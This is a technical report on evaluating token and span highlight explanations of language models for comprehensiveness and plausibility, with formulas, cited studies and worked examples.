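# Evaluating explanation methods for language models on comprehensiveness and plausibility together

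## What comprehensiveness and plausibility measure

An input highlight explains a language model's prediction by marking the parts of the input text that mattered to the prediction. If a model labels a film review as negative, for instance, the highlight might fall on "dull" and "far too long". Researchers also call these explanations rationales or feature attributions. They are among the most common explanations of language models, partly because readers need no technical training to look at a few coloured words, and partly because most methods for producing them don't require retraining the model.

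A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual highlight is a token attribution, which gives each token a score estimating how much it mattered to the prediction. The reader normally sees only the tokens with the highest scores. Some tasks, however, require a model to compare two texts, such as a claim and a piece of evidence in fact checking. A list of isolated words does not show which word in the claim relates to which word in the evidence. For this reason, Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes token attributions from token-pair explanations, which score pairs of tokens, one from each text, and from span-pair explanations, which score pairs of spans (runs of adjacent tokens, such as phrases).

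People who evaluate highlights commonly want them to be both comprehensive and plausible. A highlight is comprehensive if removing the highlighted text changes the prediction, and plausible if people find that text a sensible reason for the prediction. It is not obvious that one highlight can be both. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared token, token-pair and span-pair explanations of the same models. They found that token attributions tended to be more comprehensive, while span pairs agreed better with the words that human annotators had marked, and they described this as a trade-off. Whether it is a trade-off depends first on what the two scores measure.

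### Faithfulness and plausibility

Comprehensiveness is one aspect of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to humans. Neither implies the other. Their example is a system in which a second component learns from human-written justifications to write one for each prediction. Its output will probably sound reasonable, since that is what it learned to produce, but nothing ensures that it reflects the process that led to the prediction.

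A convincing but inaccurate explanation can do more harm than a clumsy one. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual grounds. An odd-looking explanation would at least put the judge on guard, but a plausible, unfaithful one, they write, "may be the worst-case scenario". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives more everyday examples. A clinician who uses an unfaithful explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence may come to rely on the wrong grounds. A developer looking for the irrelevant feature behind an error may correct something else. US lenders who refuse credit must by law state their principal reasons, so for them an unfaithful explanation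 is also a legal problem.

Some evidence suggests that people are misled by explanations of this sort. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent studies in which people often found a language model's explanation persuasive even though its prediction was wrong. In those studies, the models explained their own answers in prose. Fluent prose may well be more persuasive than a few marked words, so the size of the effect for highlights is still unknown.

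An explanation can help people make better decisions without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a thought experiment. Suppose an explanation system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users will find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they will trust the model when it is right and perform better, even though the system chose the words at random.

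They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. Such tests should not rely on human-provided labels either, because an explanation has to account for the model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of classifying explanations as faithful or unfaithful. Testing faithfulness therefore requires experiments on the model, while testing plausibility requires evidence from people.

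### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The usual experiment on the model is to delete text and see what happens. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave this experiment the form that most later work follows. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which human annotators marked the evidence for each label, and it comes with two deletion scores. Write p(x) for the probability that the model assigns to its predicted label when it reads the full input x, and R for the set of highlighted tokens. The label stays fixed while the text changes. Then:

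comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in a model's predicted probability when the highlighted words are removed. If a model gives a 90% probability that a review is negative, and 30% without the highlighted words, the highlight's comprehensiveness is 0.60. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted words are kept, so if the model still gives 85%, the sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, which roughly means that the prediction depends on the highlighted words and little else. Comprehensiveness is negative when removing the highlighted words raises the probability.

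Both formulas take a set of tokens, but a token attribution gives each token a score. DeYoung and colleagues handle this in two ways. The first selects the k tokens with the highest scores, where k is the average length of the human highlights in the dataset. The second deletes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averages the drops in probability, so the result does not depend on a single cut-off. They also report the result for random scores as a baseline. LIME estimates importance by fitting a simple model to the predictions on altered copies of the input. On e-SNLI, a dataset of short sentence pairs, its averaged comprehensiveness was 0.44, compared with 0.08 for random scores. Such figures mean little without the baseline, because they depend on the model as well as on the explanation.

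DeYoung and colleagues also call a human highlight comprehensive when the annotators marked all the evidence for a label, not just enough to support it. This sense describes the annotation and doesn't involve a model. From here on, "comprehensiveness" refers to the deletion score.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree sharply. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, give two examples that use human annotators' highlights. In the first, a Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks, and the annotator marked only one. That attack alone was enough to sustain the model's prediction, but deleting it lowered the probability by just 0.001 because the other attack was still there. In the second, one sentence says that a man sits on a couch and the next says that he is laying down on it. The annotator marked "sits" and "laying". Deleting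 these two words lowered the prediction's probability by 0.999, but the model had almost no confidence in the label when given only those words. Carton and colleagues attribute this to the model not having learned the rule that a person would expect. Shanklin and colleagues show that the conflict is general and that the two scores can rank the same two explanations of a prediction in opposite orders, so a good result on one can't replace a good result on the other.

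### Signs and counts

Carton and colleagues report sufficiency scores of 1.0 and 0.002 for those two cases. ERASER's formula would give zero (or slightly below) and 0.998. Both formulas use the same drop in probability, but Carton and colleagues subtract it from 1, so that a higher score is better, and treat negative drops as zero, so that the score stays between 0 and 1. A reader who compared scores across the two papers without converting them would mistake a very poor result for an excellent one.

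Other papers count changed or preserved predictions instead of measuring probabilities. In the framework of Sun and colleagues, a highlight scores 1 for comprehensiveness if removing it changes the predicted label, and 0 otherwise. It scores 1 for sufficiency if the highlighted tokens alone produce the original label. The framework averages each score over highlights of different sizes and over all inputs, and higher is better for both. *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) counts predictions in the same way, but replaces the removed tokens with a placeholder so that the text keeps its original length.

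Counting label changes and measuring the drop in probability can give different results. Suppose there are two possible labels and deleting a highlight lowers the probability of the predicted one from 0.95 to 0.60. ERASER's comprehensiveness is 0.35, a substantial effect, but the count is 0 because the label stays the same. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 scores 0.02 by ERASER's formula and 1 by the count. The count has the advantage of tracking the label, which is what a user sees, but it misses changes in probability that don't change the label. Averaging over many inputs and highlight sizes reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

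*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses a variant that takes differences in log probability, which keeps the direction of ERASER's scores but lets them exceed 1. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, describe "soft" versions that perturb each token in proportion to its score and so need no cut-off. With all of these measures, the altered text may be unlike anything the model was trained on, and researchers disagree about how much this distorts the scores.

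The rest of this report uses ERASER's convention. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the highlight is removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlight remains, and lower is better. Results from studies that count changed or preserved predictions instead, or that reverse the sign, are labeled where they appear.

### Agreement with human highlights

Plausibility is harder to measure automatically because it depends on how people react to an explanation. Researchers usually approximate it by computing how much a model's highlights overlap with those of human annotators, who read an input with its correct label and mark the words that justify the label. In e-SNLI, each example consists of a premise and a hypothesis, and the label records whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" case). Annotators had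 to mark at least one word in each sentence for a contradiction and at least one word in the premise for an entailment, while for a neutral pair they could mark words only in the hypothesis. A highlighting method's agreement with these annotations therefore depends partly on how well it matches rules set by the dataset's designers.

The simplest measure is token F1. Precision is the share of the model's highlighted tokens that the annotators also marked, recall is the share of the annotators' tokens that the model's highlight contains, and F1 combines the two. If E is the set of tokens in the explanation and H the set in the human highlight, then

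token F1 = 2 × |E ∩ H| / (|E| + |H|)

where the bars denote the number of tokens in a set. The score runs from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for identical sets.

Intersection over union (IOU) compares two spans by dividing the number of tokens they share by the number that at least one of them covers. DeYoung and colleagues count a predicted span as a match if its IOU with some human span exceeds 0.5, and compute an F1 score from the matches. They wanted a more lenient measure than exact matching, which rejects a span for one extra token even though that token rarely changes the meaning. The threshold is still strict for short spans, as the worked example below shows.

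Token F1 and IOU need a definite set of tokens, whereas average precision uses the whole ranking. It is the sum of the precisions at each step down the ranking, starting from the highest score, with each precision weighted by the gain in recall at that step. A method does well if the tokens that annotators marked come near the top. Sun and colleagues report the mean of average precision over all inputs, and ERASER reports a similar measure, the area under the precision-recall curve.

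The realistic maximum for each of these scores is below 1, because annotators do not fully agree with each other. In e-SNLI, the token F1 between one annotator and the majority of three averaged about 0.80. Agreement is weaker on more subjective material. Muscato and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for the highlights in HateXplain, a collection of social media posts labelled for hate speech. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Annotators can choose the same label but highlight different words. Using the majority's tokens as the reference hides that difference, so a method may be penalized for a highlight that one of the annotators would have chosen.

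### Agreement and what people find plausible

Overlap with an annotator's marks is not the same as how convincing people find an explanation, so Banerjee and colleagues call token F1 "span agreement" rather than plausibility. They also had people rate the plausibility of a sample of explanations, and found an overall correlation of 0.67 between span agreement and the ratings. The correlation was 0.71 on e-SNLI, 0.66 on FEVER (a fact-checking dataset), and 0.60 on HateXplain. Agreement is therefore a reasonable proxy for plausibility across many examples, but it leaves more than half of the variation in the ratings unexplained, so a small difference in agreement between two methods is weak evidence of which one people would prefer.

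*UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2021) includes a user study that shows how agreement with human highlights can fail as a proxy for plausibility. Five annotators saw 50 sentences from film reviews, each with a highlight and the model's predicted label, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the highlight fitted the label. Human highlights averaged 4.00, and the best of the UNIREX methods 3.96. A rival method called A2R+P averaged only 2.97, although it had scored high on agreement. Human highlights justify the correct label, but the A2R+P model often predicted the other one. It would mark the words that make a review positive and then call the review negative. Its agreement score was still high because the score compares only the highlights and ignores the predicted label. The annotators' ratings were only slightly consistent with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.16, where 0 is chance), so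 the smaller differences in the study deserve little weight, but a gap of a whole point with such a clear cause is hard to dismiss.

Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that plausibility ratings depend on the rater. A layperson may find an explanation convincing because of its technical vocabulary, while a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning. They also criticize comparison with a single human explanation, because it treats one valid justification as the only one. Most of the studies that compare tokens with spans measure agreement rather than ratings, so their results are informative about plausibility only to the extent that agreement is a good proxy for it.

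Explanations are also evaluated on simulatability and complexity. Simulatability is how much an explanation helps a person, or a second model standing in for a person, predict the first model's output. Complexity is how evenly the importance scores are spread, usually measured as their entropy. It is low when a few items account for most of the total importance.

### A worked example

Comprehensiveness and agreement can diverge, as this example with invented numbers shows. The premise is "A man is sleeping on a bench", the hypothesis is "A man is running in the park", and the model predicts a contradiction with probability 0.95. Masking a token lowers that probability by a fixed amount: 0.30 for "sleeping", 0.25 for "running", 0.10 for "bench", 0.08 for "park", 0.01 each for "on" and "in", and zero for any other token. The effects add up, so masking "sleeping" and "running" together lowers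 the probability by 0.55. The annotators marked "is sleeping" and "is running".

Each explanation has a token budget of four, meaning that it may highlight four distinct tokens. The budgets are equal because removing more text usually removes more evidence. One explanation highlights the four tokens with the largest effects, and the other highlights the two verb phrases as spans.

| | Top-scored tokens: sleeping, running, bench, park | Spans: "is sleeping", "is running" |
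|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Token F1 (higher is better) | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The comprehensiveness scores are sums of the masking effects, 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.08 for the tokens and 0.30 + 0.25 for the spans, since "is" contributes nothing. Two of the four top-scored tokens are among the annotators' four, so token F1 is 2 × 2 / (4 + 4) = 0.50, while the spans match exactly. Sufficiency follows from the same additive rule. Masking everything has a total effect of 0.75, so the drop from keeping only the highlighted text is 0.75 minus the highlight's comprehensiveness. Sufficiency therefore always ranks explanations in the same order as comprehensiveness when effects are additive. The couch and the Wikipedia comment show that real models are not additive.

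The other measures of agreement give different results for reasons unrelated to the model. As a one-word span, "sleeping" has an IOU of exactly 0.5 with "is sleeping", and so does "running" with "is running". The token explanation's IOU-based F1 is therefore 0 if a match has to exceed 0.5, but 0.67 if 0.5 is enough, since two of its four predictions then match. Average precision for the full token ranking is 0.64 because the two verbs rank at the top, but each "is" has a score of zero and ties with six other tokens at the bottom.

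Counting changed predictions would also alter the comparison. Removing the top-scored tokens leaves "contradiction" at 0.22. The other two labels share the remaining 0.78, so at least one of them must score higher, and the prediction changes. Removing the spans leaves "contradiction" at 0.40 and the other two labels with 0.60 between them. The prediction stays the same if that 0.60 is split evenly, but changes if "neutral" gets more than 0.40. The example doesn't give the split, so the count could either exaggerate the gap between the two explanations or erase it.

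An F1 of 1.00 also does not establish that people would find the spans more plausible. Readers might be just as satisfied with "sleeping", "running", "bench" and "park", which convey most of the meaning without the two auxiliary verbs. The annotators seem to have marked "is sleeping" rather than "sleeping" because they habitually marked whole phrases, not because they judged that "is" helps make the sentences contradict each other. But F1 measures agreement with the marked tokens regardless of why they were marked. With a budget of four tokens, matching both instances of "is" means leaving out "bench" and "park", which lowers comprehensiveness by 0.18. A budget of six would fit all of these tokens, which matters when designing a method that combines token scores with spans.

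## How token and span explanations are computed

In the worked example, the effect of masking each token was given. In practice, an explanation method has to estimate these effects, and different methods give different estimates. Sun and colleagues based each explanation in their comparison on Shapley values, integrated gradients or attention weights. Each technique scores single tokens and has a variant that scores token pairs. A network clustering algorithm then turns the token pairs into span pairs, so any weakness in the pair scores carries over to the spans.

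### Token scores

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's payoff among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the input features (here, tokens) as the members and the model's output as the payoff. Let f(S) be the output when the model sees only the tokens in the set S, and let n be the number of tokens. The Shapley value of token i is

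φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The factorials have a simple meaning. If the tokens appear one at a time in random order, φ(i) is the average change in the output at the moment when token i appears.

For the two-word review "not good", a model might give "negative" a probability of 0.50 with both words masked, 0.60 with only "not" visible, 0.10 with only "good" visible, and 0.90 with both visible. "Not" raises the probability by 0.10 if it appears first and by 0.80 if it appears second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. "Good" lowers the probability by 0.40 if it appears first and raises it by 0.30 if it appears second, so its Shapley value is −0.05. The two values add up to 0.40, which is the difference between the probability with both words visible and the probability with both masked. Lundberg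 and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores that have this property, give absent features a score of zero, and never lower a feature's score when the model changes to rely on that feature more.

Calculating Shapley values exactly is slow because it requires the model's output for every subset of the tokens, which means about a million runs for a 20-token input. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. It is a version of LIME whose weights favour subsets that are nearly empty or nearly complete. Even with this approximation, Sun and colleagues sampled only 4,000 examples from each part of their datasets, largely because the Shapley-based methods required so much computation.

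Integrated gradients are much cheaper. A gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the input, but the gradient at the input itself can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x would get no credit for the rise. Their solution is to add up the gradients along a straight line from an uninformative baseline x′ to the input x:

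IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

For text, x consists of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The baseline x′ can be an embedding of zeros or of a mask token. A token's score is the sum of the scores for each number in its embedding, and the token scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). The calculation usually takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

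Integrated gradients and Shapley values both reach the right total, but they can divide it differently. For example, when a function returns the smaller of its two inputs and they change from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". Later work has shown that several sets of axioms uniquely identify integrated gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each of these results fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. So the mathematics doesn't determine which ranking of tokens is right.

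Attention weights control how much each token's internal representation draws on every other token's. Obtaining them takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes them anyway. A transformer computes several sets of them in each layer, one for each "attention head". Sun and colleagues score a token by the attention weight between it and the first token, using a single head in the last layer. To choose that head, they look for the one that contributes most to the classification, a method they take from *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023).

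Researchers have long doubted that attention weights measure importance. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often fail to correlate with gradient-based scores, and that very different patterns of attention can produce the same prediction. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) is slightly more favourable. It found that items with higher weights often had a larger impact on the decision, but that the weights often failed to identify the items that mattered most. Using only one head may also lose information. *Learning to Explain* (2026) keeps the weights from every head and in both directions, and trains a small network to learn which ones indicate importance.

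### Scores for pairs of tokens

The score of −0.05 for "good" doesn't show that "good" strengthens the prediction once "not" is present. *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions* (Masoomi, Hill and colleagues, 2023) introduced bivariate Shapley values, which do show this. The score φ(i | j) uses the same formula as φ(i) but keeps only the sets S that contain token j. For "not good", φ(good | not) is half of 0.30, or 0.15, and φ(not | good) is half of 0.80, or 0.40.

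One word's effect on another's influence can differ sharply from the reverse effect. In the sentence "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful", ordinary Shapley values rank "surprisingly" among the most influential words and show it pushing the model towards a positive label. Masoomi and colleagues found that "surprisingly" has no influence when "worst" is present, but "worst" keeps its influence alongside "surprisingly". "Worst" and "awful" each cancel the other's influence, so the model treats them as interchangeable.

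Sun and colleagues pair a token i from one text with a token j from the other and average φ(i | j) and φ(j | i) to get a single score for the pair. This score can be high even when the tokens don't interact. In the example of the sleeping and running man, the masking effects add up, so no pair has a joint effect. Token j comes before token i in half of all random orders, so φ(i | j) is half of i's effect, and the pair's score is a quarter of the sum of the two tokens' effects. The premise's "is" has no effect and "running" has an effect of 0.25, so this pair scores 0.0625. "Bench" and "park", which both affect the prediction, score only 0.045. A word with no effect can therefore rank highly because of the word it is paired with.

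With attention, the pair score is simply the average of the attention weights between the two tokens. The counterpart of integrated gradients is layer-wise attention attribution, from Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*. It builds on an earlier method that scales all the model's attention weights A up from zero and integrates the gradients along the way:

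ATTR(A) = A ⊙ ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(αA) / ∂A ] dα

where ⊙ multiplies the entries one by one. The trouble is that attention in the upper layers depends on attention in the lower ones, so scaling every layer at once can distort the gradients. Ye and colleagues scale one layer at a time, let the model compute the others as usual, and add up the results over heads and layers. This takes a separate integral for each layer, which means twelve for the BERT model that Sun and colleagues used.

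Ye and colleagues also describe a model that correctly answered "yes" to a question that depended on two films both being documentaries. Integrated gradients highlighted the word "documentary" in both descriptions, as a reader would expect, but the model still answered "yes" when the researchers replaced either or both of these words with "romance". The layer-wise pair scores looked less plausible because they highlighted links with the question instead, but they better indicated how the model would behave.

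### From token pairs to span pairs

A list of isolated word pairs can be hard to read, and Sun and colleagues give this lack of coherence as their reason for moving to spans. They use a method from Ray Choudhury and colleagues. Every token becomes a node in a graph, and each token in one text is connected to each token in the other by an edge weighted by the pair's score. No edges connect tokens within the same text.

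The Louvain algorithm then sorts the tokens into groups. Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008) developed it in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* and tried it on a mobile phone network with 2.6 million customers, so a few dozen tokens are no burden. It looks for groups with a high modularity, meaning that the edges within groups carry more weight than chance would predict:

Q = (1/2m) × Σ [ Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m ]

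The sum runs over nodes i and j in the same group, Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between them, kᵢ is the total weight of the edges at node i, and m is the total weight of all edges. *Network-based drug repurposing for MYH9-related nephritis* (2026), a biomedical study that uses the same algorithm, describes its two phases. In the first, each node starts in its own group, and the algorithm moves nodes into neighbouring groups whenever that raises Q. In the second, it merges each group into a single node. It repeats both phases until Q stops rising.

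This procedure does not use word order. Afterwards, adjacent tokens in the same group join into spans, and each span from one text pairs with each span from the other text in that group. Two neighbouring words end up in one span because they link to the same words in the other text, whether or not they form a phrase.

The following invented scores for the sleeping and running man show what can go wrong. Each edge has the same weight in both directions, and all other words score zero.

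| | is | running | park |
|---|---|---|---|
| **is** | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 |
| **sleeping** | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| **bench** | 0 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Louvain puts "is sleeping" and "is running" in one group and "bench" and "park" in another, for a modularity of 0.37. Leaving each "is" in its own group would give 0.29. Each "is" has a total weight of 0.12, but 0.10 of that goes to the verb in the other sentence. Whether adding a lone token to a group raises modularity depends on the share of the token's weight that goes to that group, not on its total weight, so weak tokens easily end up in spans.

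The sources differ on the next step, scoring the span pairs. Ray Choudhury and colleagues add up the scores of the token pairs. Sun and colleagues describe their score as an average over the token pairs, but their printed formula divides the sum by the number of tokens instead.

| Span-pair score | "is sleeping" and "is running" | "bench" and "park" |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the pair scores | 0.62 | 0.30 |
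| Sum divided by the number of token pairs | 0.155 | 0.30 |
| Sum divided by the number of tokens | 0.155 | 0.15 |

"Sleeping" and "running" have the highest score of any token pair in the matrix, at 0.40. Including their two auxiliaries lowers the average over all token pairs to 0.155, which ranks the verb phrases below "bench" and "park". Summing the scores ranks the verb phrases well above that pair, but it favours long spans because every extra word with a positive score raises the sum. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens only partly corrects for this, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of tokens.

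### SpanEx and human spans

To find out which spans people would connect, Ray Choudhury and colleagues created SpanEx, a dataset of 7,071 examples, with 3,865 from SNLI (the collection of sentence pairs on which e-SNLI is based) and 3,206 from FEVER. Three professional annotators worked on every example after practising on 200 from each source. They saw the correct label, marked matching spans in the two texts, and classified each match as a synonym, an antonym or a hypernym (a more general term). The relations had to fit the label; a contradiction, for instance, had to contain at least one antonym.

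The annotators marked spans at two levels. For "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", the high-level matches are "two women" with "two men" and "are running" with "are walking". The low-level matches are between the smallest meaningful parts, such as "running" with "walking". Low-level spans were usually one token long, and high-level spans averaged about 2.5 to 6.5 tokens, depending on the relation.

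Annotators often disagreed about where a span should end. In SNLI, all three marked exactly the same pair in only 24% of the distinct high-level matches, but in 65% they marked pairs that shared at least one token on each side.

Longer human spans also score lower per token. Ray Choudhury and colleagues deleted the annotated spans and divided the fall in probability by the number of deleted tokens. For antonyms in SNLI contradictions, the fall per token averaged 0.215 for low-level spans and 0.088 for high-level spans across six models. They attribute the difference to extra words in the high-level spans that the model doesn't need.

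The researchers tested their Louvain spans with deletion experiments but did not measure the overlap with the human spans. The three top-ranked Louvain pairs were much better than random phrases at preserving the prediction on their own, but clearly less comprehensive. The researchers call this "modest success". In one contradiction, the method correctly matched "One tan girl" with "a boy", but in another it matched "feeling" with "is". They acknowledge that a span may start or end in the middle of a phrase, and that the method can't produce both high-level and low-level spans. Louvain also assigns each token to only one group, whereas the annotators could match a span with several others.

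Sun and colleagues measured the overlap with human annotations using average precision on a scale from 0 to 100. With attention scores from BERT, the Louvain span pairs reached 57 on SNLI, compared with 34 for random span pairs. With Shapley scores they reached only 30, below the random baseline, possibly because bivariate Shapley values are high for strong tokens whether or not they interact. Shapley scores did beat the random baseline on SNLI with BART, the other model in the study. On FEVER, where the texts are longer, the best results were 28 against a random 19 for BERT and 23 against 17 for BART. Sun's later statement that these spans resemble human annotations describes the attention results on SNLI reasonably well but overstates the other results.

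### Spans fixed in advance

The alternative is to choose the spans before computing any scores. A parser can divide a text into syntactic phrases, and simpler software can divide it into sentences. The boundaries then make sense to a reader and do not shift with noise in the scores, but they may not match the parts of the text that the model uses. Phrases from a parser may also differ from the spans people would choose. The SpanEx annotators were shown each sentence's syntactic structure as a suggestion but could depart from it, because units of meaning do not always match units of grammar.

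Explanations of generated text, where inputs are long and every output token is a separate prediction, often use fixed units such as sentences. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) score the influence of every earlier token on each generated token. They then split the prompt and the output into sentences and, for every pair of sentences, average all the scores between the tokens of one and the tokens of the other. These averages become the edges of a graph, which they use to trace how the prompt indirectly influences the answer through the sentences in between.

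Like the average over a span pair, this average can fall as the sentences get longer, even if the model relied on the same word to the same extent. Suppose one word in the prompt has an influence of 0.8 on one word of the answer, and all other scores are zero. The sentence score is 0.8/25, or 0.032, if both sentences have 5 tokens, but 0.8/400, or 0.002, if both have 20. If a sentence contains several facts, its score also doesn't show which of them mattered. *TokenShapley* (2025) makes this objection and scores individual tokens of the source text instead, which improved attribution accuracy by 11–23% on two benchmarks.

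Scoring many output tokens doesn't require a separate run for each one. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) applies Shapley values to models that read both images and text. It feeds the model the finished answer, so a single run per subset gives the probabilities of all the answer's tokens. With an input of 200 tokens and an answer of 50, each run processes 25% more tokens than it would with the input alone.

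When spans are fixed, a method can also skip token scores and remove whole spans. Walker and Ewetz do this for their perturbation method because it is more efficient. In one of their tests, they deleted the highest-scoring prompt sentences first and tracked the probability of the original output. A smaller area under the resulting curve is better. For Llama 3 8B on a set of multi-step questions, direct deletion gave an area of 0.31, and integrated gradients averaged over tokens gave 0.41. The test favours direct deletion because it removes sentences in much the same way as that method does. The two methods also differ in more than the averaging. Still, removing a whole span captures the joint effect of its words, which an average of token scores can miss. For "not good", the two Shapley values average 0.20, but masking the whole phrase lowers the probability by 0.40.

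## Whether the definitions allow an explanation to be both

Comprehensiveness depends only on the model, the input and the highlight, as Zhou and Shah (2022) point out in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. Agreement depends only on the highlight and the annotators' marks. A high value of one therefore doesn't rule out a high value of the other. Suppose that a model labels a film review negative based entirely on the words "dull" and "far too long", that each of these four words raises the label's probability, and that annotators marked the same words. A highlight of those words has a token F1 of 1, and no other highlight can be more comprehensive, because the rest of the text has no effect.

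The trade-off that Sun and colleagues measured therefore can't follow from the definitions. It must come from what the models rely on and what the annotators mark, or from the methods that produced the explanations.

Some researchers see a more basic conflict. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) argues that an explanation can hardly be both complete and interpretable, since the most accurate ones are difficult for people to follow. In the extreme case, according to *ExSum* (2022), a literal trace of the model's computation would be the most correct explanation of a prediction and also the hardest to understand. But this conflict is about how much detail to give. A four-word highlight gives the same amount of detail whichever words it marks, so fixing the highlight's size removes most of the problem, though adjacent words are still usually easier to read than scattered ones.

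### What a fixed budget implies

Let k be the token budget and C(R) the comprehensiveness of a highlight R. Any set of spans that covers at most k tokens is also a set of at most k tokens. The best choice among all token sets therefore can't be worse than the best choice among span sets:

max C(R) over all token sets within the budget ≥ max C(R) over all span sets within the budget

The two sides are equal if a span can be a single token, because every set of tokens is then also a set of spans. The restriction matters only if spans must be longer or follow phrase boundaries. In the example of the sleeping and running man, the best four tokens scored 0.73 on comprehensiveness. If every span needs at least two tokens, the best choice is "sleeping on" and "running in", which scores 0.57. Neither is a phrase, and their token F1 against the annotators' spans is 0.50, the same as for the four separate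 tokens. The annotators' spans, "is sleeping" and "is running", scored 0.55 on comprehensiveness. In this case, requiring adjacent tokens lowers comprehensiveness somewhat and does not improve agreement unless the spans happen to be the ones people chose.

The best token set also scores at least as high as the best span set on token F1, and on any weighted sum of the two scores. If span methods agree better with annotators in practice, the reason must be how they choose their highlights. Requiring spans may well help with that choice by ruling out many poor candidates. For example, a text of 20 tokens has 4,845 sets of four tokens, but only 153 in which every token has a highlighted neighbour.

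### When token scores miss the best highlight

A token attribution scores each token and doesn't compare whole sets of tokens. Its k top-scored tokens are the most comprehensive set of that size if the tokens' effects add up and the scores measure those effects. Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "linearity assumption" for the idea that parts of the input contribute independently. They find that both heat maps and deletion tests rely on this assumption, but are careful not to endorse it.

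Redundant words violate the assumption. Zhou and Shah give the example of a review that calls a film "great, superb and beautiful", where removing any one adjective may leave the prediction unchanged. A simple invented model shows how this affects a highlight. The model starts with a probability of 0.25 that a review is positive. It adds 0.40 if the review contains "great", "superb" or both, and 0.25 if it contains "moving". A review with all three words gets 0.90.

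| Word | Drop when only this word is removed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| great | 0 | 0.20 |
| superb | 0 | 0.20 |
| moving | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With a budget of two tokens, single-token removal ranks "moving" first and scores "great" and "superb" the same as words that have no effect. Shapley values give both synonyms credit but also rank "moving" first, which leaves room for only one of them. Both highlights have a comprehensiveness of 0.25, because at least one synonym remains and still contributes the full 0.40. The most comprehensive highlight is "great" and "superb", at 0.40.

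A method that removed the two synonyms together would find their joint effect. If they are adjacent, scoring spans is enough, but if they are in different sentences, the method has to consider groups of separated tokens. Scoring pairs doesn't necessarily help, because each synonym's bivariate Shapley value given the other is zero, as with "worst" and "awful". The most important pair in the review would then rank last.

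*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) suggests how much comprehensiveness is lost in practice when token scores determine the highlight. It instead searches directly for the best highlight containing a fixed number of tokens. The search starts from ten random sets of tokens, tries changes to each, and keeps a change only if it improves the score. Every method compared had the same computing budget, typically 1,000 passes through the model. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about a passage, deleting the highlights found by search lowered the model's probability by 72.8 percentage points on average, compared with 52.0 for the tokens that LIME scored highest. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, the difference was only 0.2 points. Search came first in nine of ten comparisons, seven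 of them statistically significant.

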